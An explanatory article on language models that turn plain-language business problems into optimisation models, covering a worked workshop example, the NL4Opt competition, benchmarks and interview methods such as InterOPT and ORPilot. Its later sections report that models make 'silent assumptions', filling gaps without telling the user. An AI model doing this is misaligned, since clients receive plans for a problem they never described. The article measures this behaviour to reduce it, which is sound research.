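# Language models that turn business problem descriptions into optimisation models

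## What an optimisation model is and how language models came to write one

An optimisation model is a decision problem in mathematical form. It has quantities to choose, conditions that every acceptable choice must meet, and one quantity to make as large or as small as possible. Companies use such models to plan production, route vehicles and roster staff, and the field that builds them is called operations research. The savings can be large. *Synthesizing mixed-integer linear programming models from natural language descriptions* (Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau, 2023) cites a planning model at Ford Motor that saved 250 million dollars.

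Software solves the finished model, but someone has to write it first, and few people can. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of customers of Gurobi, a company that sells such software, in which 81% held advanced degrees. Since the NL4Opt competition in 2022, researchers have been trying to get language models to do the writing. The business describes its problem in plain words, and the language model produces the mathematics and the program that solves it.

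### A workshop with two products

A small workshop makes desks and shelves. It earns 60 on every desk and 40 on every shelf. A desk takes 4 hours of work and 2 boards, and a shelf takes 2 hours and 2 boards. The workshop has 80 hours and 50 boards, at least 5 shelves must go to the showroom, and it can only make whole units. How many of each should it make?

The workshop chooses how many desks (d) and shelves (s) to make, so d and s are the decision variables in the formulation (another word for the optimisation model). The rest of the description becomes arithmetic on d and s.

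```
maximise     60d + 40s
subject to   4d + 2s ≤ 80     (hours)
             2d + 2s ≤ 50     (boards)
             s ≥ 5            (showroom)
             d ≥ 0
             d and s whole numbers
```

The first line is the objective and the lines under it are the constraints. A plan that meets every constraint is feasible. Making ten desks and ten shelves is feasible (60 hours, 40 boards) and earns 1,000. Making twenty desks and five shelves would earn 1,400, but it is not feasible because it needs 90 hours. The description leaves out d ≥ 0 because people already know that a workshop cannot make a negative number of desks, but the model must include it to rule out negative values.

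The problem has two variables, so it can be drawn on graph paper. If we ignore the whole-number requirement for now, the constraints define a four-sided region of feasible plans. Because the objective is linear, some corner of that region is at least as good as every other point in it, so we only need to calculate the objective at the four corners.

| Desks | Shelves | Hours used | Boards used | Earnings |
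|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 17.5 | 5 | 80 | 45 | 1,250 |
| 15 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 1,300 |
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |

The best corner is 15 desks and 10 shelves, worth 1,300. Both quantities happen to be whole numbers, so the workshop can build them. Multiplying the hours and boards constraints by 10 and adding them gives 60d + 40s ≤ 800 + 500 = 1,300. The left side is the objective, so no feasible plan can earn more than 1,300.

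This plan uses all the hours and boards, so those two constraints are binding. The showroom constraint has slack, since it requires 5 shelves and the plan has 10.

If the objective and constraints are all linear, the formulation is a linear program when the variables may be fractions, and an integer program when some or all of them must be whole numbers. The two can give different results. If the workshop had an 81st hour, the linear program's best plan would be 15.5 desks and 9.5 shelves, worth 1,310. But both products take an even number of hours, so a workshop that builds only whole units would leave the extra hour unused and still earn 1,300.

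*NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) writes the general case as minimising cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0, with a chosen subset of the variables restricted to whole numbers. Here x lists the decisions, c holds the cost of one unit of each, and each row of A, with its entry in b, is one constraint. Flipping the signs in c turns a maximisation problem into this form. If the subset is empty, the problem is a linear program. A whole-number variable limited to 0 or 1 can represent a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to open a second showroom.

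Graph paper is only useful for problems with two or three variables, and industrial models can have a million. Larger problems need a solver, software that finds the best feasible decision for a given formulation. The classic method for linear programs, simplex, moves from corner to corner of the feasible region as long as the objective improves. For an integer program, a solver typically starts with the linear version, which allows fractions. If a variable comes out fractional, the solver splits the problem in two (for example, at most 15 desks in one branch and at least 16 in the other). It discards any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far.

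### Description, written model and solver code

The workshop's problem now exists in two forms: a paragraph of business prose, which is the description, and a block of mathematics, which is the written model. A solver can process neither as it stands. It needs a third artefact, the solver code. In AMPL, a programming language for optimisation models, the code could look like this:

```
var d integer >= 0;
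var s integer >= 5;
maximize earnings: 60*d + 40*s;
subject to hours:  4*d + 2*s <= 80;
subject to boards: 2*d + 2*s <= 50;
```

Astorga, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs*, define the automated task as two steps, first turning the description D into a written model M and then turning M into code C. A language model can produce a range of outputs, each with some probability, and the probability of a particular pair is p(M, C | D) = p(M | D) × p(C | M). In this scheme the second step works only from M, so it cannot recover a rule that the first step lost.

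*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for auditing finished formulations, counts a result as correct only if the written model faithfully encodes the description and the code faithfully carries out the written model. Wording does not count against it, so d + s ≤ 25 is a good way to write the boards constraint.

Astorga and colleagues consider the first step much the harder one, citing earlier studies in which it caused most of the errors. It requires knowledge of the business and a choice among many possible sets of variables and constraints. Mistakes in it can also go unnoticed. A solver can report that a formulation has no feasible plan or takes too long to solve, but it cannot check whether the formulation matches what the business meant. Suppose someone reads the showroom rule as "at most 5 shelves". The formulation still runs, and the solver returns 18 desks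 and 4 shelves, worth 1,240, which is the best plan under the misread rule. This is a silent error, meaning that the formulation runs and returns an answer but encodes a different problem from the one intended.

The second step is closer to routine translation. Astorga and colleagues used an ordinary parser for it, with no language model, and the parser handled every problem in their experiments. But when a language model writes the code, it can leave out a rule that is in the mathematics. If the ">= 5" after the shelves in the code above is changed to ">= 0", the program only rules out negative shelves. The solver still returns 15 desks and 10 shelves, worth 1,300, because the showroom constraint was not binding. The mistake can go unnoticed for months. But if the earnings on a desk rise to 90, the program plans 20 desks and no shelves, when the correct answer is 17 desks and 6 shelves.

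### The NL4Opt competition

The NL4Opt (Natural Language for Optimization) competition ran at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022. Most of its organisers worked at Huawei Technologies Canada and had already built a pilot system. *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models from Problem Descriptions* (Ramamonjison, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes this tool, which suggests a formulation piece by piece while the user accepts, rejects or edits each piece. Systems in the competition also suggested formulations, but without a user to review them.

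In *NL4Opt Competition*, Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues (2023) report a dataset of 1,101 word problems, split into 713 for training, 99 for development and 289 for the final test. A team of 20 engineers and operations researchers spent three months on the first 600, then added the rest with the help of a tagging model trained on those. The training problems all concern sales, advertising or investment. Three quarters of the test problems come from production, transport and the sciences, so that a system could not win by memorising the phrasing of one trade. In the pilot study, one method's accuracy was 0.88 on familiar subjects and 0.45 on new ones.

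The problems are very small, with an average of 2.08 variables and 2.83 constraints. The workshop problem, with two variables and three constraints besides the obvious d ≥ 0, is typical. All the problems are linear programs. Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau say that such problems are taught in the first week of a university course, and note that in most of them the variables should have been restricted to whole numbers. None has yes-or-no variables or logical rules ("if we open this site, we must close that one").

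The organisers split the task into two subtasks, the first of which was tagging. *A Novel Approach for Auto-Formulation of Optimization Problems* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the six kinds of tag with a problem about a hotel that hires cleaners and receptionists. "Cleaners" is a variable, the weekly wage of 350 dollars is a parameter, and the 100 workers the hotel needs are a limit. "Minimum" is the direction of a constraint, "minimize" is the direction of the objective, and "the wage bill" is the objective's name. The score was F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of a system's tags that were right and R is the share of the true tags that it found. Ning, Liu and colleagues' team came fourth in one subtask and third in the other.

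In the second subtask, the systems had to generate the formulation. They received the text with the correct tags, so tagging mistakes could not affect the result. Most entries first produced a marked-up statement of the objective and of each constraint, which a fixed program then converted into a table of coefficients. The table always treats the objective as something to minimise and writes every constraint as "at most", so several coefficients in the workshop problem change sign.

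| | Desks | Shelves | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (minimise) | −60 | −40 | |
| Hours | 4 | 2 | 80 |
| Boards | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Showroom | 0 | −1 | −5 |

Each row is one declaration. The scoring program compared an entry's rows with the reference rows, problem by problem, and computed

accuracy = 1 − Σ min(FPᵢ + FNᵢ, Dᵢ) / Σ Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is the number of reference declarations in problem i, FPᵢ the number of rows in the answer that match nothing, and FNᵢ the number of reference rows that the answer lacks. The minimum stops one disastrous answer from costing more than its own problem. An answer that leaves out the showroom row has one error in four declarations and earns 0.75. That is a generous mark for a formulation of the wrong problem.

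More than 150 teams registered, but only 19 made valid submissions for tagging and 9 for formulation. Infrrd AI Lab won the tagging subtask by taking a majority vote among five models, which gave an F1 of 0.939 against 0.906 for the organisers' baseline. In formulation, where the baseline's accuracy was only 0.610, the University of Illinois team UIUC-NLP reached 0.899 with BART-large, a text-to-text language model that is small by later standards. The team put the tags into the text as markup and had the model generate all the declarations at once. Ning and colleagues added a rule, which now looks dated, to correct numbers that do not occur in the problem. If the model wrote 6,500 and the text contained only 65,000, the rule changed the number to 65,000.

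After the competition closed, the organisers gave the test problems to ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model), with no tags and no training on the dataset. It scored 0.927. Experts marked its answers by hand, whereas a program had marked the teams' answers, so the scores are not fully comparable. Still, a general chatbot had matched or beaten specialised systems that took months to build, and it had done both subtasks at once. Its most frequent mistake was a wrong coefficient in a constraint, followed by constraints that did not belong in the model.

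These scores are calculated per declaration, but a solver needs every declaration in a problem to be correct. The dataset has just under four declarations per problem. If ChatGPT's errors were independent, an accuracy of 0.927 would mean that only about three quarters of its formulations were entirely correct. Errors probably cluster in the harder problems, so the true share may well be higher, though not 93%.

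Some of the problems were also faulty. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts review the test set, with at least three confirming each fault, and estimated that at least 26.4% of the problems were defective. The hotel problem, for example, requires at least 100 workers and a weekly wage bill below 30,000 dollars. Its cheapest workers cost 350 dollars each, so 100 of them cost 35,000 and no feasible plan exists. Such a fault could go unnoticed in the competition because the scoring compared coefficients and never ran a solver. The 26.4% cannot be used directly to correct the 2022 scores, because Xiao and colleagues describe an answer key of optimal values, which the competition did not score.

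### From word problems to client projects

Later benchmarks did run a solver, and most adopted a simpler test called objective-value match, which counts a formulation as right when its best value equals a reference value. *SemOPT* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty formulations, describes this test as the standard protocol. The test is easy to run, but it would pass the workshop code even with the showroom rule missing, because that code still returns the correct value of 1,300.

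Structural correctness means that a model's variables, constraints and objective match the intended problem, regardless of the value the model produces. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) divides this into separate questions, such as whether two formulations allow the same plans and whether they rank those plans in the same order. A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the others.

The two tests can give different results in practice. In one benchmark problem that *SemOPT* reports, the investor must invest exactly 200,000 yuan, but the generated formulation allowed any amount up to 200,000. The optimal values still matched because the best plan spent all the money.

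The problems have grown as well. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 general benchmarks from 2022 to 2025. NL4Opt, the oldest, contains only linear programs, while later ones add integer, nonlinear and dynamic programs. The descriptions also became longer, and some included tables. MIPLIB-NL has the largest problems. According to *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), experts created its 223 problems by taking real industrial models from a public library and working backwards to plain-language descriptions. Each problem has between a thousand and a million variables. Language models that do well on short word problems mostly fail on the MIPLIB-NL problems.

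A description of that size cannot include all the numbers, which in a real company would be in databases anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore separate the numbers from the description. In most versions of their tasks the description contains no figures, and the language model has to write one file for the structure (hours per unit times units, summed over products, at most the hours available) and another for the data. The data tables can include irrelevant columns. Some figures need calculating first, such as a net profit from revenue and expenses, and others need forecasting from past observations.

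*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 31 tasks in 10 industries, drawn from paid consulting projects worth 3.68 million dollars in total. The language model receives a business brief and the client's data files. The brief is incomplete, as real ones are, so the model has to ask a simulated client for the missing facts.

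## What business descriptions leave unstated

A manager can know a business thoroughly and still describe it incompletely, because people rarely mention what they take for granted. George Dantzig, who developed the simplex method in 1947, had this problem when he used linear programming to plan his own diet. He told the story in a 1990 essay, according to Conversable Economist's *when george dantzig optimized his personal diet problem* (2025). The first plan had him drinking large amounts of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan had him eating about 200 bouillon cubes a day. A solver applies only the constraints in the formulation, so the formulation must include limits that a dietician would apply without being told.

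An unstated constraint is a rule that the business takes for granted and leaves out of the description. Many come from the habits of a trade. A dispatcher who asks for the cheapest delivery routes may not mention that the vans return to the depot in the evening, because they always do. Someone who plans rosters works within the legal minimum rest between shifts every day and may no longer think of it as a rule. Physical facts also go unstated. No manager would bother to write that a shelf a workshop builds this week and doesn't sell will still be there next week.

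Other rules are missing because the manager has never heard of them. Sales may not know how often a supplier delivers, and purchasing may not know what sales has promised to a customer. *The Fifth Column*, a practitioner's account from 2026, describes one of the world's largest manufacturers, where dozens of planners used spreadsheets to coordinate production across several continents and hundreds of suppliers. Their plans were feasible only because nobody saw all the constraints together, and people handled the contradictions through office politics and manual overrides. Any one of those planners could have described the problem honestly and still left out rules that the others worked under.

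### How analysts find the missing rules

For *It Was a Magical Box* (2025), Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models. All were based in the United States and had completed at least one project outside academia. Six were PhD students, and the others worked in fields such as logistics, transport and consulting. They had about ten years of experience on average. The interviews lasted 44 minutes on average. Participants described one or two past projects, drew the steps as they talked and pointed out where the work had got stuck.

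The interviewees said that first descriptions tend to be vague or informal, and some contradict themselves. One engineer in defence said that requests are "never specific enough from a modeling perspective". A transport analyst with more than a decade of experience said that 99% of the time, something is missing from the customer's point of view. The customer looks at the model and objects that the business can't do that, and the analyst answers that nobody mentioned it. The 99% is one person's impression, and the researchers did not count missing constraints. But seven of the 15 interviewees described showing draft plans to people who know the business, and this often revealed missing requirements.

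Analysts start with meetings, emails, company documents and site visits. One interviewee found that people respond best to specific questions. A consultant described asking early on how the client will measure whether the project has delivered value, and stressed the need to infer what people leave unsaid. Knowledge of the problem is usually spread over several people, whose accounts may conflict, and those who do the work every day can be the hardest to reach.

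The analysts then build a small model and look for what is wrong with it. One PhD student first runs the model with no constraints, then adds them one at a time, checking whether the solution behaves as expected. A software engineer who worked on course schedules said that showing people a proposed solution is the best way to make them look at it critically and ask whether it would work for them. Dantzig also found his missing rules by looking at solutions and recognising absurd diets, since he could hardly have listed them all in advance.

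Several interviewees called filling these gaps one of the longest and hardest parts of a project, and the modelling that follows can exceed the customer's budget. A language model that filled the gaps by itself would save much of that time, but the consultant worried that people without training in optimisation could get a wrong answer from such a tool and not know it. Lawless and colleagues spoke only to model developers, so the study does not include the views of clients, who might say that the analyst never asked for the missing information.

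### Kinds of unstated constraint

In their work on auditing formulations, Li and colleagues catalogue the errors that language models make (a later section covers the full classification). Many involve a rule that a description may never state. The simplest rules limit the values that a variable can take, like d ≥ 0 and the whole-number rule in the workshop's model. Without them, a solver can use a negative shipment to cancel out a real one, or open 0.4 of a warehouse. A language model can also add a rule that doesn't belong. A plant that mixes ingredients by weight can use 2.7 tonnes of one of them, so a whole-number rule would exclude good recipes.

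A related rule keeps a yes-or-no decision consistent with its corresponding amount. If an investor decides against a stock, the amount invested in it must be zero. Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau's system adds this rule automatically as x ≤ M × y, where x is the amount, y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and M is a number large enough not to restrict x when y is 1. When y is 0, x can't be more than 0. Their problem descriptions don't have to mention the rule, because it follows from what "deciding against" means.

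Balance and conservation rules connect one period or place with the next. If the workshop plans several weeks ahead, its formulation needs an equation like this for every week:

```
closing stock = opening stock + shelves made − shelves sold
```

Without an equation linking each week's stock to the previous week's production, the solver can fill next week's orders with shelves that nobody built, which is cheaper than building them. Similar equations apply to cash, hospital beds and battery charge.

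The stock equation also needs conditions on the opening and closing stock. If the formulation does not fix the opening stock, the solver can assume the workshop starts with as many shelves as it needs, at no cost. Shelves left over after the last week earn nothing in the model, so the best plan will usually run the stock down to zero. Unless the workshop is about to close, it needs some stock in reserve.

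Default business rules are the normal practices of a trade, like vans returning to the depot. Li and colleagues give the example of an airline roster that covers every flight and leaves enough time for connections, but can still be unusable if a crew's first flight leaves from a city where the crew isn't, or its last flight lands somewhere the crew can't get home from. Crews normally start and finish at their base, or follow set rules for nights away.

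The last kind covers forbidden actions. Some factories use driverless vehicles that follow a fixed track. If the formulation has a variable for every pair of points in the building, not just those directly joined by track, the solver can send a vehicle where there is no track. Some actions also need equipment or a place that the description doesn't mention. A plan might load an order at ten o'clock without assigning it to a loading bay.

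Removing a constraint from a formulation can never make the optimal value worse, because every plan that was feasible before is still feasible, and it often makes the value better. A formulation with a missing rule therefore tends to have a better optimal value than the correct one. Li and colleagues note that missing business rules are often hard to spot because the objective value and the coverage still look good.

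### What general knowledge can supply

Almost every kind of unstated constraint has a part that anyone could work out and a part that depends on the particular business.

| Kind | General knowledge | Only the client |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negativity and whole numbers | Nobody sells half a desk | Whether a half-finished desk can wait until next week |
| Balance and conservation | Unsold stock carries over | Whether late orders wait or are lost |
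| Start and end conditions | The storeroom holds some amount today | How much it holds, and how much must remain |
| Default business rules | Drivers need rest | What the staff agreement adds to the legal minimum |
| Forbidden actions | Vehicles cannot pass through walls | Which routes the site manager has closed |

Benchmark designers already expect language models to supply the general part. *FrontierOR* (2026) contains 180 tasks based on operations research papers. Its plain-language descriptions omit common-sense properties such as non-negativity unless the context is too thin to imply them, but a checking program rejects any answer that violates them. For the business-specific part, a language model needs access to the client. Wang and colleagues followed this division in their consulting tasks, where a simulated client reveals business facts but doesn't help with the modelling.

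*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact test of whether a description is complete. A description passes if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to a formulation with the same structure, meaning the same variables, constraints and objective. If two plausible ways lead to different structures, someone has to find out which is right.

They illustrate the difference with a factory that has 15,000 production hours available and a demand for 1,000 units. The hours imply an upper limit, so no clarification is needed. But the demand could mean that the factory must make exactly 1,000 units or that it may deliver some of them late, and each rule needs different constraints.

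The test depends heavily on which completions count as plausible. A limit of 15,000 hours may not be firm if the factory can pay for overtime, and someone who knows the factory might well ask about it. People who know a trade can think of more completions than people who have only read about it, so they will find gaps in descriptions that look complete to others.

### Three readings of 12 shelves

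Suppose the workshop's brief also says, "our regular customer wants 12 shelves". The 12 refers to total output, including the five for the showroom. The added sentence has at least three plausible readings.

| Reading | Added constraint | Desks | Shelves | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | s ≥ 12 | 13 | 12 | 1,260 |
| Ceiling | s ≤ 12 | 15 | 10 | 1,300 |
| Wish | None yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

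If the customer has placed a firm order, 12 shelves is a minimum. The 50 boards are enough for 25 pieces of furniture, so making 12 shelves leaves boards for 13 desks. This plan takes 76 of the 80 hours, so the boards are now the tighter limit. It earns 40 less than the original plan.

The ceiling of 12 shelves makes sense if the regular customer is the only buyer, because any beyond 12 would go unsold. The original plan has only 10 shelves and already meets this constraint, so the solver returns the same answer as it would without the sentence in the brief.

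Alternatively, the customer might want 12 shelves but accept fewer. The workshop then has to weigh the 40 in earnings against the customer's disappointment over two missing shelves. It can't identify the best plan until someone says how much earnings it would give up to avoid each missing shelf. A later section includes this amount in the objective.

Higher earnings are not a reason to prefer one of the first two readings, because if the order is firm, the plan worth 1,300 leaves the customer two shelves short. The remark about total output also matters. If the customer's 12 shelves came on top of the five for the showroom, the workshop would have to make at least 17, and the best plan would be 8 desks and 17 shelves, worth 1,160.

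### When to fill a gap and when to ask

An analyst who leaves a rule out is also making an assumption. For example, a routing model that doesn't require vans to return to the depot lets them finish anywhere. In practice, the analyst has to decide which gaps they can fill without asking.

General knowledge is enough when any sensible client would give the same answer. Asking a manager whether the number of desks may be negative would waste time in an already slow process, and the manager might start to doubt the analyst. The case for asking is strongest when reasonable businesses would answer differently and the answer would change the plan, as with the 12 shelves. An analyst who picks a reading there is making a decision about a customer relationship that the workshop should make.

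Li and colleagues list the return to the depot among the default rules that a formulation should contain even if nobody states them. Ge and colleagues warn against assuming almost the same rule without checking. In their example, a language model assumes that a courier must return to the starting point, although the user does not say whether this is required. Both can be right, because businesses differ. A haulage firm usually wants its lorries back at night, but a courier who drives her own car may go straight home after the last parcel, so the word "courier" alone does not show whether the rule applies.

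Language models may be especially likely to choose the textbook version. *OPT-Engine* (2026) tested them on classic problems such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. Accuracy held up well when the wording became more complicated or the objective changed, but it fell substantially when even simple constraints were added. The paper attributes this to the models' reliance on familiar formulations that are probably common in their training data. The added constraints were stated in the text, so the result is only indirect evidence about unstated ones. Still, a model that struggles with stated departures from the textbook version seems likely to assume that version when a description leaves details out. For the courier, the textbook round trip would include a drive back to the depot that she never makes.

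A language model makes what Ge and colleagues call a silent assumption when it treats one answer as settled although nobody has confirmed it. The model can avoid this by asking the question or listing the point as unresolved. The analysts Lawless and colleagues interviewed similarly write down their assumptions and check them with the client. This takes much less of the client's time than a long interview, provided the client can understand the list. A manager may not understand "s ≤ 12", but can probably say whether the regular customer would accept 10 shelves.

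## Asking for missing rules before writing the model

A language model can interview a client much as an analyst does. The first experiments with such interviews used the NL4Opt word problems. In *Synthetic Dialogue Dataset Generation using LLM Agents*, Abdullin, Molla-Aliod and colleagues (2024) set up conversations between two copies of GPT-4. One played a business owner who had the full problem description, while the other played an analyst who had to learn everything by asking questions. At the end, the analyst gave a summary, which the owner accepted or corrected. Of the 476 conversations, 97% reached a summary before the limit of 40 messages.

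Abdullin, Molla-Aliod and colleagues (2025), in *Can An LLM Elicit Information From Users In Simple Optimization Modelling Dialogues?*, later compared this analyst with an easier version, in which GPT-4 saw the problem and wrote both sides of the conversation. Five computer science students rated 50 conversations and found the analyst that had not seen the problem nearly as good, but they often disagreed about individual questions. Whenever the analyst produced a summary, another language model compared it with the full problem description, which a real manager would not have, and told the simulated owner what was wrong. The problems are also so small that a short standard questionnaire would probably cover most of them.

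### When a description is complete

On larger problems, the analyst has to decide which questions are worth asking and when to stop. Ge and colleagues express their completeness test, which the previous section gave in words, as a formula. Let P be everything the client has said so far, and let B(P) be the set of plausible ways to fill in what P leaves out. For each way c of filling the gaps, φ(P, c) is the structure of the resulting formulation. The description is complete if

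|{φ(P, c) : c ∈ B(P)}| = 1

The vertical bars denote the number of different structures. In the earlier example, the client has not said where the courier's day ends. If she must return to her starting point, the formulation needs a constraint that brings her back, and the drive back counts towards the distance. If she can go home from the last address, the formulation leaves out both. The count is therefore at least two, so the description is incomplete. Once the client answers, one of the two structures drops out. The description may still be incomplete, for example because nobody has said whether the delivery times are firm.

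A missing number doesn't change how many constraints the model needs. For example, the capacity constraint for a van that holds 40 parcels is the same as for one that holds 60, except for the figure.

Nobody can list every plausible way to fill the gaps in a real description, so the formula defines completeness but can't be used to check it. Ge and colleagues measured how well language models find gaps by removing facts from complete descriptions.

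### The OR-Clarify benchmark

Ge and colleagues' benchmark, OR-Clarify, has 100 cases. They split each complete task into single facts, left the business setting and the numbers visible, and kept any fact that the visible text already implied. They randomly hid about half of the remaining facts about objectives, constraints and assumptions. This gave 178 hidden facts, one to five per case, which they graded by severity.

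| Grade | Effect if the fact is missing | Example | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Can change the problem itself | Whether a route must return to its start | 75 |
| P1 | Can make the formulation incomplete or materially wrong | Whether unmet demand carries a penalty | 83 |
| P2 | Affects a secondary detail | Whether vehicle schedules can run past midnight | 20 |

The tested model reads the incomplete description and has up to 20 turns to question a simulated user. The user knows the hidden facts but answers only the current question. The conversation ends when the model says it is ready to write the formulation or runs out of turns.

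Another language model then judges the transcript, counting a hidden fact as recovered only if the tested model asked about that specific point or explicitly checked an assumption about it. A general question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" doesn't count, although a real client might answer it with the missing rule.

The main score is the share of runs in which the model recovers every P0 and P1 fact in the case. The judge also counts the silent assumptions the model makes about hidden facts during the conversation.

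Anthropic's Opus-4.8 did best, recovering all of these core facts in 58% of runs, both when it asked open questions and when it offered multiple-choice answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 scored between 43% and 51%. Models released since then may do better.

The four models asked roughly two to four questions per run and made between 0.42 and 0.71 silent assumptions. Cases had an average of 1.78 hidden facts, so the models silently filled in about a quarter to two fifths of them. The real share would be higher, because the conversation ends before the model writes the formulation, and to write it the model has to decide how to handle every hidden fact, including those that never came up.

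### InterOPT's ledger and ORPilot's interview

Ge and colleagues' own method, InterOPT, keeps a written list of gaps, which they call a ledger. Each turn goes as follows:

1. The language model reads the description, the conversation and the ledger, and looks for new gaps. It searches six areas: objectives and trade-offs, the scope of the decision, operating constraints, time boundaries, relationships between decisions or things, and whether rules are firm or flexible. It can add up to three entries, each with supporting evidence from the text, and their status is "open".
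2. The model decides whether to ask a question or stop.
3. If it asks, it drafts three questions, each about an open entry if there are any.
4. A selection step picks one of the three. It looks first for questions that could change the objective, then for business rules, then for the scope of the decision.
5. The status of that entry changes to "asked", and the user's answer joins the conversation.

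For the workshop whose regular customer wants 12 shelves, the ledger might look like this after one question:

| Gap | Area | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Is 12 shelves a firm order, a ceiling or a wish? | Firm or flexible rules | Asked |
| Can the workshop pay for overtime beyond 80 hours? | Scope of the decision | Open |
| Must it finish every desk this week? | Time boundaries | Open |

An entry's status changes to "asked" even if the manager gives a vague reply, such as that the customer is "usually pretty flexible". The next question then has to be about one of the open entries. The ledger also doesn't control when the conversation ends. The model can stop while entries are still open, or because it never noticed a gap. With open questions, the judge found that InterOPT had stopped too early in 203 of 500 runs (40.6%).

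*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) interviews the user as a consultant would. It asks at most one question at a time and keeps a running summary until the objective, decisions, constraints and data needs are clear. It then shows the user the summary for correction.

In one of Xie's tests, the user wanted to plan production and shipping for a supply chain over 12 months. After nine questions, ORPilot's summary treated production costs, revenues and storage limits as different for each month, and allowed for stock at the start. None of the questions had covered these assumptions, but the user saw them in the summary and corrected them all. However, the user did so by explaining which quantities "don't have to be indexed over periods", and few managers could read a list of parameters that closely.

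ORPilot then asks for the data files and states how it will interpret missing rows. In this test, a missing row for production capacity meant unlimited capacity, and a missing holding cost meant zero. These rules were scattered through the instructions for 12 files, and the user replied only that the files were ready. If the workshop forgot to enter its 80 hours under such a rule, the solver would treat working time as unlimited.

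Experts can also do some of the work of finding questions before any client arrives. In *AgentMILO*, Gaddam, Zhang and colleagues guide the questions with knowledge graphs that experts designed for production planning and single-traveller routing.

Ge and colleagues adapted ORPilot's interview to their benchmark and compared it with InterOPT, using DeepSeek V4 Pro for both.

| Question format | Method | All core facts recovered | Silent assumptions per run | Questions per run |
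|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Basic questioning | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |
| Open | ORPilot's interview | 58.3% | 0.27 | 4.9 |
| Open | InterOPT | 53.8% | 0.56 | 4.8 |
| Multiple choice | Basic questioning | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Multiple choice | InterOPT | 67.5% | 0.37 | 10.0 |

ORPilot's interview came first when the questions were open-ended, and InterOPT came first when they were multiple choice. Ge and colleagues never tested ORPilot's interview with multiple-choice questions, but it might have done well with those too.

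When using open questions, ORPilot's interview and InterOPT asked almost the same number, but the interview left half as many silent assumptions. This may be partly because the interview covers the objective, decisions, constraints and data as standard topics, whereas InterOPT depends on the model identifying each gap.

InterOPT asked twice as many questions in the multiple-choice format as in the open format, and the later ones still uncovered facts after the simpler methods had levelled off. Ge and colleagues therefore attribute its weaker result with open questions to early stopping. Another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the reason. They removed the second stage, so that the search for gaps also selected each question and determined when to stop. This version asked 9.5 open questions per run but recovered all the core facts in only 50.6% of runs. The extra questions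 reduced silent assumptions to 0.25 but did not complete the description more often.

Perhaps having to write three possible answers makes the language model ask about a specific rule, while an open question can stay general. Multiple choice doesn't help by itself, though, since GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both did worse with it. Compared with basic multiple choice, InterOPT needed nearly eight more questions per run to raise recovery by 17 percentage points. A company might accept the extra questions for an optimisation model it will use all year, but a dispatcher who needs a route this morning probably wouldn't.

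### Missing numbers

OR-Clarify leaves the numbers visible, but real clients omit numbers too. Suppose the workshop's description says that a desk takes "a few hours", and the language model guesses 3. The solver will then plan 20 desks and 5 shelves. If a desk actually takes 4 hours, that plan needs 90 hours, but the workshop has only 80.

*SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) looks for such guesses in the solver code. It has a language model write the code and list the numbers it had to supply. An ordinary program then compares the numbers in the code with those in the description. SAILOR gives each unsupported number a range, from a hundredth to a hundred times the guess, and solves the problem again with different values to see how much the result changes. With desks at 4 hours each, for example, any showroom minimum up to 10 shelves leads to the same plan, so a wrong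 guess within those limits does no harm.

The system scores each possible question as

score = ΔH × (0.5 + 0.5s)

where ΔH is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the number, and s, between 0 and 1, measures the number's effect on the solution. SAILOR asks the question with the highest score, puts the answer into the code and solves the problem again.

To test SAILOR, Sadeghi and colleagues replaced influential numbers in seven existing benchmarks with phrases such as "a certain wage". They then measured how often its objective value matched the reference value across 1,723 problems. When SAILOR kept the language model's guesses, the values matched in 5.6% to 34.2% of problems, depending on the benchmark. When it asked questions instead, the range was 27.0% to 87.6%, with an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions per problem.

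The solver-based ranking made no clear difference. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the match rate was 66.4% with it and 66.1% without, and the released version leaves it off. This isn't very surprising, because SAILOR could ask up to 30 questions and rarely had to choose between them. The ranking might matter more with a client who will only answer two. But this test wouldn't be a fair way to find out, because Sadeghi and colleagues chose which numbers to hide using much the same measures of influence that SAILOR uses to rank its questions.

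The choice of language model mattered far more. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the code instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, the match rate on one industrial benchmark fell from 64.3% to 9.5%. A formulation with the wrong structure is still wrong when its numbers are correct. On the hardest benchmark, even complete descriptions led to a match in only 46.0% of problems.

The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It gave exact values even when SAILOR asked only whether a number was above or below a threshold. A real manager might give a less definite answer, such as that a desk takes three hours, or five if the apprentice makes it.

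In a narrow field, a system can start with a list of the numbers it needs. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, built an assistant for stock control with a table of 12 items, such as delivery time, storage cost and the largest possible order. Each item stays "undefined" until the conversation settles it, so the assistant is less likely to skip a question or make up an answer. Established algorithms then calculate when to reorder and how much. To test the assistant, they trained a simulated manager on hundreds of real conversations, so its answers could be vague or inconsistent.

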